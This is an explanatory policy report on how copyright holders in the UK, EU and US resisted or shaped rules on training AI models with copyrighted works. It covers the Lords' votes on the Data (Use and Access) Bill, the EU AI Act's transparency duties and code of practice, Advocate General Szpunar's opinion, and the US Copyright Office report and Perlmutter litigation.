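Amendment 49D was less comprehensive than the drafts the government had already rejected, but it would still have required AI companies to give copyright owners enough information to identify which of their works a developer had used and how it had obtained them. It covered any service that offered an AI model and had either a significant number of UK users or the UK as a target market, so it would have reached American companies that train their models in the US. Ministers could have set lighter rules for small companies.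 They would have had six months to draft the regulations after publishing a report on copyright and AI, which the Commons had already amended the bill to require, as a concession. Kidron reckoned creators would have certainty within 18 months of the bill becoming law.

Kidron's next version, Amendment 49F, required only a ministerial statement on the scale of infringement and a draft bill, both within three months of the report. She called it a "just in case" amendment. The Commons replied that the statement was unnecessary and the deadline inappropriate, and this time did not mention money.

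### Five defeats

The table lists every Lords vote on the issue. The Commons figures come from Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) and its companion pages.

| Lords vote, 2025 | What the Lords backed | For–against | What the Commons did | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Duties on crawlers and developers, with a regulator | 145–126 | Removed the clauses | UK Parliament |
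| 12 May | Amendment 49B: regulations on transparency | 272–125 | Rejected it on 14 May, 297–168 | UK Parliament; Beyond the Vote |
| 19 May | Amendment 49D: regulations within six months of the report | 289–118 | Rejected it on 22 May, 195–124 | UK Parliament; Beyond the Vote |
| 2 June | Amendment 49F: a statement and a draft bill | 242–116 | Rejected it on 3 June, 317–185 | UK Parliament; Beyond the Vote |
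| 4 June | Insisting on Amendment 49F | 221–116 | Offered reporting duties instead on 10 June | Parallel Parliament |

Accounts differ on the vote totals and the number of defeats. *Government should have “leapt at opportunity” to save creative industries says Kidron* (Complete Music Update, 2025) reported 287 votes in favour on 19 May, two fewer than the official record. It also called that vote the third defeat, which is correct counting from January. By 4 June there had been five defeats counting from January, or four counting from the start of ping-pong in May. A tally of all defeats on the bill is higher, because the government also lost votes unrelated to copyright, including one on how to record people's sex, which UK Parliament recorded as 164 to 152.

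The law firm Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary “ping-pong”* (2025) counts "nine rounds" of ping-pong. The two Houses considered each other's amendments on nine separate days between 12 May and 11 June, so the firm was probably counting each House's turn. The government's chief whip in the Lords complained on 11 June about the last four rounds, presumably counting the bill's trip to the other House and back as one round. By then peers had spent nearly 44 hours on the bill, including nine and a half on those four rounds (Westminster Brief).

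### Why the Lords gave way

The Lords could have blocked this bill entirely. Under a convention called double insistence, described in the Hansard Society's *Ping pong and packaging*, a bill dies if the Lords insist on an amendment, the Commons insist on rejecting it and neither offers a compromise. The Parliament Acts let the Commons override the Lords after about a year, but only on bills that began in the Commons, and this one began in the Lords. Ministers badly wanted the bill, partly because the EU was waiting for it before deciding whether personal data could keep flowing freely to the UK.

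The threat was not credible, however, because hardly any peers were willing to carry it out. Before the vote on 4 June, Kidron promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. She had checked with the parliamentary clerks that her motion could not bring the bill down by itself. The bill also contained a power she had fought for in an earlier campaign, to preserve a child's data for the coroner after the child's death. The Conservative front bench had already announced that a responsible opposition would not keep sending the bill back to the Commons.

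Labour's rebels were also starting to return to the government's side. Lord Knight supported the government on the issue for the first time on 4 June, because the elected House had made its view plain and the bill was in danger. Lord Brennan, another Labour supporter of the campaign, declined to vote with Kidron for similar reasons. In his speech, he warned that the major record labels were negotiating with AI music companies and would leave songwriters out of the deal.

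Peers who defended the fight could point out that it was less unusual than ministers made it sound. Lord Russell had learned from the Lords library that 14 bills since 1997 had started in the Lords and gone through at least three rounds, and that two of those had reached five.

Lord Berkeley made one more attempt on 11 June. His amendment would have required AI firms to publish a statement of the copyright works they used, except for those they had licensed. Copyright owners would have enforced it in court, at no cost to the state, and firms could have avoided disclosure by buying licences. It was arguably the cleverest of the drafts, but it came too late. He withdrew it without a vote, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *The UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill passes as Lords concede*, and the bill became law on 19 June (Vaz, 2025).

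### What ministers conceded along the way

None of the five defeats produced a transparency duty, but ministers made some concessions between them. The Commons had already added a requirement to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within a year. On 2 June the minister in the Lords, Baroness Jones, offered to extend the report to enforcement and models trained overseas, to publish both documents within nine months instead of a year, and to give Parliament a progress statement after six months if they were not ready (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The final exchange of amendments wrote these promises into law (Parallel Parliament). Kyle also set up working groups of creators and technologists.

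Kidron thought these were small changes, and as policy they were, because a duty to write a report does not commit a government to any particular conclusion. But it meant that ministers could not quietly drop the subject and had to put their evidence in writing by a fixed date. Ministers had also confirmed repeatedly in Parliament that developers who copy works in the UK need a licence unless an existing exception applies. That closed off one way the government might have reinterpreted the law without amending it.

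### The March 2026 report

The government published both documents on 18 March 2026, just as the nine months ran out. In its report, it said it no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out. It gave three reasons: the strength of feeling in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and how quickly AI and other countries' rules were changing.

Some AI developers and researchers also complained that an opt-out would leave the UK with stricter rules than its competitors, so it would fail to attract the investment that was supposed to justify it. The proposal was easier to abandon because its supporters were lukewarm, which is one of several reasons to be careful about crediting the campaign with the whole result.

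Ministers worded their retreat cautiously, saying they would not change copyright law until they were confident that a reform would help both the economy and creators. They did not choose an alternative to the opt-out or rule out returning to it. In the meantime, they proposed to gather evidence, watch foreign lawsuits, work with industry on best practice for disclosure and leave the licensing market alone.

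### What the economists could not show

The impact assessment, published as the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option. In December 2024 officials had concluded that the existing law failed to meet the government's aims. Fifteen months later they declined to say which of the four options was best. Their findings on each were roughly these:

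- Leaving the law alone would probably let the licensing market go on growing, but UK copyright would remain a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in Britain.
- Requiring licences in all cases would extend to models trained abroad and sold in the UK. This might bring creators more money, but some foreign developers might delay their products or leave the British market, which would slow the adoption of AI across the economy.
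- An exception without an opt-out would help the AI sector most and might reduce investment in creative work.
- An exception with an opt-out would have uncertain effects, because everything depended on how many owners opted out and whether the technology worked. If developers went on training elsewhere, opting out in Britain would make little legal difference.

Officials knew of no frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, that a company was training in a UK data centre, which weakens both sides' arguments. An exception would have legalised something that was hardly happening in Britain, and developers would have needed other reasons to move their training there. Defeating the exception also did little to restrain American companies. To change that, rights holders would need option 1 or something like Kidron's amendment, which would have applied to services with UK users.

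The campaign often cited the size of the creative sector, which Kidron had put at £126bn. In the assessment, officials valued it at £146bn for 2024, against about £12bn for the AI sector, but £62bn of that came from software and computer services, which includes many AI companies. Without that category the creative industries were worth about £84bn, still seven times the AI figure, so the campaign's political point holds. The government's hopes for AI rested on other businesses using it, which officials thought could add £55bn to £140bn to the economy in 2030, though they called these estimates highly uncertain.

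The creators' evidence also had large gaps. In one survey by a collecting society for artists, 22% of respondents said AI developers had used their work, and 63% did not know whether they had. That uncertainty is a good argument for disclosure, because nobody can estimate the harm to creators, or the price they could charge, without knowing which works developers used.

### What rights holders won, and what they did not

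Rights holders' most urgent demand was for the government to drop its preferred option, and they succeeded. They also got the two statutory documents and a cabinet minister's public admission that he had handled the matter badly. British law on AI training did not change.

Rights holders did not get option 1, which most respondents to the consultation had asked for, or a transparency duty. They got paid only where companies chose to sign licences, and the government had decided not to intervene in the licensing market.

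This split is close to what research on lobbying would predict. Rights holders could stop the exception if ministers hesitated at one stage, before there was a bill. But a transparency duty had to pass the Commons, where the government had the votes to reject it despite five wins for rights holders in the Lords. Publicity and famous supporters helped with both aims, but at most they changed the outcome on the exception.

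Besides money and votes in the Lords, rights holders were helped by the fact that the government had no deadline for introducing an exception, so it could drop the plan fairly easily. Giving way on transparency would have been harder, because the government would have had to pass a law that American technology companies opposed and find somebody to enforce it. People who want new AI safety laws will probably find themselves asking for a law like this more often than asking the government to drop a plan.

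### The position since the retreat

Progress has been slow since March. The government replied on 27 August 2026 to Phelan's petition for a statutory disclosure duty. It offered to look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of creators' control over their work (Phelan), but it did not offer legislation.

The UK has also changed prime minister, and the government has reorganised its departments. On 13 October the select committee chair, Caroline Dinenage, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she also noted that the government had not held its planned summer consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face. She asked whether a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content would still publish its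 interim report in the autumn, and when the review of creators' control would appear. She wanted answers by 30 October.

Three weeks earlier, Dinenage had told the authors' collecting society ALCS in an interview (*Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026) that her committee's job was to keep pressure on the government. By December 2026 the UK still had neither a new copyright exception nor a duty to disclose.

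## What did rights holders win and lose in the European Union?

British rights holders had to stop a government from changing the law. Rights holders in the EU had the usually harder task of getting the law changed, because the exception they objected to was already in force. By the end of 2026, they had the support of the European Parliament and more than half of the member states' culture ministers, but the exception was still law.

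### The 2019 directive

The EU adopted its Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market in April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT appeared. It contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries, museums and archives mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4, the general exception, lets everyone else, including companies, mine works unless the rights holder has opted out. Those who rely on Article 4 may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

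The Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed only the research exception in 2016. Governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added the general one during negotiations. It got little public attention because the big fights over the directive were about whether platforms such as YouTube should be liable for what their users upload and whether news publishers could charge for online use of their articles. Rights holders won both fights. They probably saw Article 4 as a minor concession at the time, especially since it let them opt out.

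Article 4 would be hard to remove now. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and both the Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have to agree to it. Each member state has also written the article into its own law.

### Two duties in the AI Act

Rights holders did better with the AI Act. When the Commission proposed it in April 2021, it was mainly a product safety law and had no rules on copyright. MEPs were still working on it when ChatGPT came out, and in June 2023 they added a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training data.

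The final Act, passed in 2024, places two copyright duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, in the EU:

- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting opt-outs (Article 53(1)(c)).
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the Commission (Article 53(1)(d)).

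This is a partial exception to the prediction that rights holders would struggle to get transparency duties anywhere. Baroness Kidron later tried something similar in Britain by attaching disclosure duties to a data bill. But the European Parliament has equal standing with the Council on a law like the AI Act, so governments that wanted the Act had to offer MEPs something. In Britain, the Commons could keep voting the Lords down.

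The Act also weakened some rights holders' argument that nobody designed the 2019 exception, Article 4, for generative AI. Recital 105, an explanatory passage in the Act, says developers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. This helps owners who have opted out, but it also implies that lawmakers thought the exception already covered AI training.

### Drafting the code of practice

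The two duties are short, and their effect depends on details that the Act largely left to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can point to the code as evidence that they comply with the Act.

Nearly 1,000 participants could comment on drafts of the code, including developers, rights holders' organisations, academics and campaign groups. The AI Office also invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting, reasoning that developers would have to implement the code. Rights holders were mostly limited to written comments and large online meetings.

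The text changed, for example, in how it treated datasets that a developer gets from somebody else. This matters a great deal to authors, because a developer can get pirated books by downloading a ready-made collection, without crawling any website.

1. The first draft, in November 2024, would have had developers carry out reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract for a dataset.
2. The third draft, in March 2025, asked for reasonable efforts to find out whether the dataset's compiler had obeyed robots.txt.
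3. The final code, in July 2025, has no separate measure on third-party datasets.

On 28 March 2025 a coalition of authors', performers' and other rights holders' organisations said that no code would be better than the third draft. They objected to its reliance on robots.txt and to wording such as "reasonable efforts", which would let a developer comply without achieving much. Their position makes sense because developers could sign a weak code and argue that they had done all the Act required, whereas without a code the AI Office would have to judge them against the Act itself.

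Rights holders could not stop the code, while developers could refuse to sign it. Meta did refuse, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A voluntary code without signatories would have embarrassed the Commission, so even without any lobbying, the drafters had a reason to care more about developers' objections than about rights holders'.

### The final code and the template

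Some changes favoured rights holders. Companies that sign the final code agree not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when they crawl the web, and to exclude websites that European courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The second commitment is firmer than it was in the third draft, but it does not cover a pirate library that no authority has yet identified. Signatories must also limit the risk that their models reproduce protected works and name a contact for complaints. The code only encourages them to publish a summary of their copyright policy.

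Signatories promise to obey opt-outs made through robots.txt and other machine-readable signals that standards bodies adopt or that an EU-run process agrees on, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*. That process was still under way when the Commission wrote this reply to MEPs in 2026. Until it produces a result, a photographer who puts an opt-out in an image file cannot be sure that it counts.

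The Commission published the template for training summaries on 24 July 2025, two weeks after the code. A developer has to describe its public datasets and crawlers and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

If a large developer scraped a million domains, it would name 100,000 of them, while a small company that scraped as many would name 1,000. The large developer's list would very likely include a national newspaper's site but probably not a novelist's personal website. If the list included a bookseller's site that carried the novelist's chapters, the novelist would learn only that the developer had taken something from that site. The Commission recommends that developers answer rights holders' follow-up questions about particular domains, but does not require it.

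On 30 July a broad coalition of rights holders' organisations rejected the code, the template and the Commission's guidelines. They said officials had largely ignored the people these provisions were supposed to protect. This fits the prediction that rights holders lose ground during implementation. But the AI Act required only a summary, so rights holders were always going to find it difficult to get a full list of works through the template.

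### Parliament's resolution

Rights holders got less than they wanted from the implementation of the AI Act, so they went back to the politicians. On 10 March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Axel Voss, a German conservative, was the MEP in charge of it and had also steered the 2019 directive through Parliament.

MEPs voted on a text from the legal affairs committee, whose reasoning is in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee called current opt-out systems "often impractical" and said there was evidence of widespread infringement by AI companies, including the use of pirated sources. Its proposals went well beyond the AI Act:

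- Developers, and companies that deploy their models, should publish an itemised list of every protected work used in training. The committee rejected the argument that such information is a trade secret.
- The same duty should apply when a chatbot looks up and uses web pages to answer a question.
- EU copyright rules should apply to every developer that sells in the EU, wherever it trained its models.
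- The EU's Intellectual Property Office could keep a list of works whose owners had opted out, and could notify owners when developers used their works.

The committee's most ambitious proposal was a rebuttable presumption of use. An author who sues normally has to prove that the developer copied the book, but the evidence is on the developer's computers. Under the proposal, if a developer failed to give full information about its training data, a court could presume that it had used the book unless the developer showed that it had not. If the author won, the developer would also pay reasonable legal costs, which matters to authors who cannot afford to start a case.

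It isn't clear how much the presumption would help the author. Even if a developer used the book, the use may have been lawful under Article 4, for instance if the developer had lawful access and nobody had opted out. The committee wrote that the presumption would trigger the legal consequences of infringement, but a developer would surely argue that the exception still applied. The presumption would be most useful to authors who had already opted out, or whose books the developer could only have got from a pirated copy.

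The Parliament's resolution was non-legislative, so it binds nobody and only states what most MEPs think. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself. MEPs can formally request a proposal, but the Commission can decline if it explains why. The vote does suggest that a bill along these lines could pass the Parliament. But it was an easy vote for MEPs, since they did not have to settle the details of a law or defend them against governments.

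### The Commission's answer

The Commission's written reply, drafted that spring, was friendly and noncommittal. It welcomed the resolution and said it fully shared the aim of keeping copyright rules relevant. It promised to "explore" whether the rules needed adjusting, whether new measures could make licensing easier and whether rights holders needed other ways to get information. It also promised to investigate how to strengthen their position in enforcement, but it did not mention the presumption of use.

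The most concrete item was a study the Commission said it was finalising on a central opt-out register. The register would use digital fingerprints, short codes computed from a work's content that software can use to recognise copies. A publisher could register a novel once, and developers could then detect the opt-out in any copy, including copies on other people's websites, which the publisher's own robots.txt file does not cover.

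The Commission described the register as a complement to other ways of opting out. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries from making copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. If registering became the only effective way to opt out, authors who had not registered could argue that the EU was breaking the treaty.

On 29 September the Commission opened a consultation with a deadline of 3 November. According to The Brussels Times, it covered four topics: the use of protected works in AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and copyright in scientific research. The consultation was a further step towards a possible reform of the 2019 directive, which the Commission was already reviewing. The most important legal analysis of the exception so far came out on the day of the deadline.

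### Like Company v Google

That analysis comes from Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained its Gemini models on the sites' articles and that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced them in 2023 and 2024.

The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether training involves copying that a publisher can control and, if so, whether the Article 4 exception allows it. Its other two questions were about the chatbot's answers.

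The Like Company case was a poor test of the law on AI training. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. Like Company also relied on the right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers, which covers only online uses, and he did not consider training to be an online use. He therefore advised the Court not to answer the two training questions. The Kluwer Copyright Blog quoted his remark that the Hungarian court was "evidently lost in the AI landscape". The presumption of use was meant to help publishers that suspect a developer of using their work but can't prove it.

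Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, in case the Court wanted to deal with them. Since training involves copying, developers need either permission or an exception. He concluded from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that, as a general rule, the TDM exception covers the training of language models. The wording helps developers because the directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing text and data "in order to generate information". That information includes patterns and correlations, which a developer can plausibly say a model learns.

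He then checked his reading against the three-step test, which limits every copyright exception under international and EU law. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. Rights holders have a serious argument on the second step, because publishers now sell licences for AI training and free training arguably takes away a normal source of income. Szpunar decided that none of the three steps required a narrower reading of Article 4.

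Opting out before selling licences, the usual reply to the argument about lost income, works only for a publisher that is in a position to refuse. A small news site that depends on Google for its readers may well be reluctant to refuse Google anything. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. Schrepel considers the central one to be that publishers can bargain, which no competition authority has found to be true.

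Szpunar was more favourable to publishers on the chatbot's answers. He distinguished training a model from letting a finished chatbot fetch articles from the web to answer a question. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), whether such an answer infringes the publisher's right of reproduction depends partly on whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer merely reports the facts or recognisably reuses the article's wording, to the point where the reader no longer needs the original. The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

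If the Court agrees, news publishers will have a claim against some chatbots, but novelists and musicians will gain much less because this right belongs only to press publishers. The test is also new. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, the European Copyright Society, a group of academics, had submitted an analysis of the case that proposed nothing similar, and had warned the Court against drawing broad conclusions from uncertain facts.

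An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court, though the judges often follow it. Szpunar added that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. If the judges take his advice and do not address training, the EU will still have no authoritative ruling on whether Article 4 covers it. The judges began deliberating on 3 November, and the case was still undecided when Schrepel wrote about it on 16 November.

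### The member states' call

Rights holders could no longer count on the courts to read the exception narrowly, which made new legislation more important to them. Two weeks after the opinion, Germany and ten other countries urged the Commission to propose it, as reported in Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). By the time culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, the group had grown to 15 countries, including France, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands and Austria.

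The German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, said that creative diversity must not be free raw material for the AI industry, according to Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*. The head of GEMA, Germany's music collecting society, called the EU Council initiative a significant step and thanked Weimer for leading it. Weimer wanted fair payment, more transparency about training data and better enforcement. Hesse (2026) reported in *KI und Urheberrecht* that he also wanted AI companies to keep lawful access to protected works. So even the governments most sympathetic to creators did not appear to be asking for an end to AI training under the exception.

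On 3 December, 13 countries went further and asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Germany was behind this call too (Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026)). This may have been a separate and more specific request that fewer governments were willing to sign, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that two had changed their minds.

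The number of states would matter if there were a bill, because the Council normally needs the votes of 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population, to pass one. Fifteen states would just meet the first condition, but 13 would not. Culture ministers are also likely to be more sympathetic to artists than their colleagues responsible for industry or technology, who would have a say in their governments' final positions.

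### Payment without permission

A statutory right to payment differs from what most of the campaign had asked for. With a right to payment alone, a developer may use a work even if the owner objects, but owes the owner money for it. Many EU countries already do something similar for private copying. Buyers of devices such as phones and memory cards pay a small levy, and collecting societies share the money among rights holders.

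Germany may be considering a mixture of the two. *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) describes a German position paper of 27 November that proposes charging for AI output that competes directly with human work, instead of charging for training. Rights holders who allowed unrestricted training would get a share through collecting societies, and those who opted out would negotiate their own licences. If this account is accurate, two of the hardest questions are still open: how to calculate the fee and what counts as direct competition. A news summary that replaces a visit to a newspaper's site seems a clear case. A company's AI-written product description is much less clear, although a copywriter may have lost work because of it.

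With a levy, nobody has to prove which works a developer used or negotiate millions of contracts, so the money could reach individual creators who are left out of licensing deals. A predictable charge is also less risky for developers than lawsuits, which may help explain why Mistral supports a levy.

The sums from a levy might disappoint people. As a made-up example, a 1% levy on €10bn of annual AI revenue in the EU would raise €100m a year. The Parliament's committee said around 8 million people work in the creative and cultural sector, so an equal split would give each of them about €12.50 a year. Collecting societies would not divide the money equally, and successful artists would presumably get much more while most people got less. A large publisher or record label that can negotiate its own licences may do better without a levy, especially if the levy takes away its right to refuse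 a licence. Rights holders who agree that AI companies should pay could therefore easily disagree about a levy.

### Binding text and declarations

| | What rights holders obtained | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright directive, 2019 | A right to opt out of general mining, but not of research mining | Binding |
| AI Act, 2024 | A copyright policy and a public training summary from each developer | Binding |
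| Summary template, July 2025 | The top 10% of scraped domains, with no list of works | Sets the form of the binding summary |
| Code of practice, July 2025 | Promises on opt-outs, paywalls and pirate sites | Voluntary |
| Parliament's resolution, March 2026 | Support for itemised lists and a presumption of use | None |
| Szpunar's opinion, November 2026 | Some protection against chatbot answers, for press publishers only | None unless the Court follows it |
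| Member states' calls, November and December 2026 | Support for new legislation and a right to payment | None |

Everything in the table that binds developers dates from before August 2025. Rights holders have since gained more political support than they had when the AI Act passed, but MEPs and ministers can only amend a proposal from the Commission, which had not made one by early December 2026.

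Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the two duties in the AI Act with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. The fines give developers a reason to publish their summaries and respect opt-outs, but they do not compensate anyone whose work developers have already used. An author who wants money still has to negotiate a licence or go to court.

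## How did rights holders resist a training exception in the United States?

American rights holders faced the fair use doctrine, rather than a government proposal like the British one or an existing exception like the European one. Congress wrote the doctrine's four factors into the Copyright Act of 1976 and has since left courts to apply them to each new technology.

Developers had good reasons not to ask Congress for an exception. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google could build a search index by scanning millions of library books without permission. If judges treat training the same way, developers don't need an exception, and asking for one might suggest that they doubted their defence. Rights holders weren't keen on a new statute either, because they believe the existing one already requires a licence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part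 3* (2025), which drew on more than 10,000 public comments, noted a "lack of stakeholder support for any statutory change".

Both sides therefore tried to influence how judges would read the current law. Developers wanted the government's help, and rights holders wanted to stop them from getting it. The White House cannot rewrite the Copyright Act, but the government can file a brief supporting one side in a lawsuit. It also negotiates copyright rules with other countries, and the President can veto bills.

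### What OpenAI and Google asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for an AI Action Plan. It received 8,755 comments by the March deadline, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

OpenAI (2025) called its copyright proposals "the freedom to learn". It argued that training is fair use because its models extract patterns from works and do not reproduce them for the public. It then made four requests, asking the government to:

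- shape international discussions, and stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American AI firms;
- assess how much data American firms can get, and whether other countries are restricting it;
- open up more data that the government holds or pays for;
- monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, and weigh in where "pro-innovation principles" are at risk.

None of these is a request for a new statute. OpenAI was willing to seek legislation on another issue, since in the same document it asked for relief from state AI laws and acknowledged that this would need an act of Congress. It also complained that the US does not "clearly protect AI training by statute", which it said gave China an advantage, but it did not propose a remedy.

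OpenAI mainly argued that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Losing fair use may put American developers at a disadvantage, but OpenAI didn't estimate how large it would be. Two months later, the Copyright Office pointed out that some developers had trained systems entirely on licensed or public-domain works, though that doesn't prove that anyone could build a leading chatbot this way.

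Google's submission went a little further. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* quotes its praise for "balanced copyright rules, such as fair use and text-and-data mining" exceptions. The US has no general text-and-data mining exception, so Google could have been asking for one or just describing the sort of law it likes. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google wanted rules that "allow for the use of copyrighted, publicly available material for AI training". MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) took this as an argument for keeping fair use as it was.

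Developers also had allies that did not sell AI products. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, a law professor's submission (Sag, 2025), urged the government to be ready to act if courts rejected fair use for training. Public Knowledge (2025), a consumer group, warned that a consortium of media companies was using people's real fears about jobs to demand broader copyright. It thought broader copyright would restrict research and ordinary learning without solving the economic problem.

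### The letter from Hollywood

More than 400 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures replied in an open letter to the White House. The signatories included Ben Stiller, Cate Blanchett and Paul McCartney. They said that American entertainment supported 2.3 million jobs, and that companies as rich as Google and OpenAI could afford to negotiate licences like anyone else.

The letter accused the two companies of seeking a special government exemption. That overstated OpenAI's request, though Engadget's headline also used the word "exemption". The accusation was still effective politics, because an exemption for two of the world's most valuable companies gave people something more definite to oppose than "monitor ongoing litigation", as the opt-out had in Britain.

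The signatories also tried to widen the fight beyond entertainment by arguing that unlicensed training threatened scientists, architects, engineers and doctors too, since all of them produce copyrighted work. Schattschneider would have recommended this strategy to the weaker side, but there is little sign that doctors joined the fight.

### The Copyright Office takes a middle position

The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress and advises Congress on copyright. Its views do not bind courts, but judges may find them persuasive. It has also helped to prepare the government's position in major fair use cases. On 9 May 2025 it released a "pre-publication version" of its report on AI training.

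The office concluded that only some training is fair use. It thought much training is probably transformative, but that the result in each case depends on which works the developer used, where it got them, what the model is for and what the developer does to control its outputs. Suppose one developer trains a model on medical papers so that researchers can search for drug interactions. The model's output is unlikely to replace the papers. Another developer downloads pirated romance novels and sells a service that writes romance novels. The office thought that commercial use of the second kind "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the developer got the works illegally.

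The Copyright Office also accepted the market dilution argument, which mattered a great deal to authors. Under this argument, a romance novelist may lose sales because thousands of machine-written romances flood the market, even if none of them copies a line of her book. Courts had traditionally looked for a substitute for the particular work, and the office admitted that its approach was new.

Rights holders liked these conclusions, but they did not get everything they wanted from the report. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended no new law for the time being. It wanted the licensing market to develop by itself and asked the Justice Department to explain how antitrust law applies when owners license collectively. It considered several forms of intervention:

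- It opposed compulsory licensing, under which owners cannot refuse and the law sets the price, because such schemes are slow to design and hard to remove.
- It preferred extended collective licensing where the market fails. A collecting society would negotiate for a whole sector, including owners who had never joined, and owners could leave to make their own deals.
- It said that making owners opt out conflicts with the principle that copying needs consent, though an opt-out would be better than nothing if Congress ever created an exception.

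The office saw a circular problem in its own advice. Developers may not buy licences while they expect to win on fair use, and judges consider the size of the licensing market, among other things, when they decide whether a use is fair. A small market could therefore result from the legal uncertainty and be weak evidence of whether licensing can work.

### The attempt to dismiss Shira Perlmutter

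The day after the report came out, the White House emailed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, to say that her job was "terminated effective immediately". President Trump had dismissed her superior, Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May. He then named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official and his former defence lawyer, as acting librarian.

According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said that Perlmutter had lost her job for refusing to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's plans to mine copyrighted works. The timing makes this plausible, but the White House had dismissed Hayden a day before the report came out, so it was already replacing the Library's leaders. The Copyright Office may have hurried the report out because of her dismissal, although it cited requests from Congress. No court has yet ruled on the President's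 motive.

Perlmutter sued on 22 May. She argued that neither Trump nor Blanche had the power to dismiss her, because only the Librarian of Congress can remove the head of the Copyright Office and only the Senate can confirm a librarian. The administration replied that the Library has important executive functions and that the President could fill the vacancy temporarily under a statute on federal vacancies. Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal* reports that a district judge refused three times to protect her job during the case, because he did not think that harm to the institution counted as harm to her.

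On 10 September 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed by two votes to one in *Shira Perlmutter v. Todd Blanche* (2025). The majority thought the dismissal was probably unlawful because the vacancies statute covers executive agencies and the Library belongs to the legislative branch. They were also troubled by the allegation that a president had removed an adviser to Congress because he disliked her advice.

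On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused the administration's request to remove Perlmutter while the case continued. The order was expressly "not a ruling on the merits" (Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026)). A day earlier, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices had temporarily protected a Federal Reserve governor from dismissal. Perlmutter relied on that decision when she asked the appeals court on 31 August for a longer-lasting order (Robertson (2026), *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration answered in the autumn that *Cook* did not help her and that it should be free to remove her (Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

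She still held the post in early December, when the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, named her one of its intellectual property champions. If she loses, a successor could withdraw the report or write a different one. That would matter less now than in 2025, because judges have begun to issue their own rulings on training.

### What the White House has said

The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, made no recommendation on copyright and training, so developers did not get the official endorsement of fair use they had asked for, at least in writing.

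Trump supported the AI companies' position in his speech launching the plan. He said that paying for every article and book a successful AI programme learned from was "not doable". He compared training to a person reading an article and learning from it, and said that China was not paying. He added that AI should not be able to copy or plagiarise an article. The speech had no legal force, and he did not follow it with a copyright order or bill.

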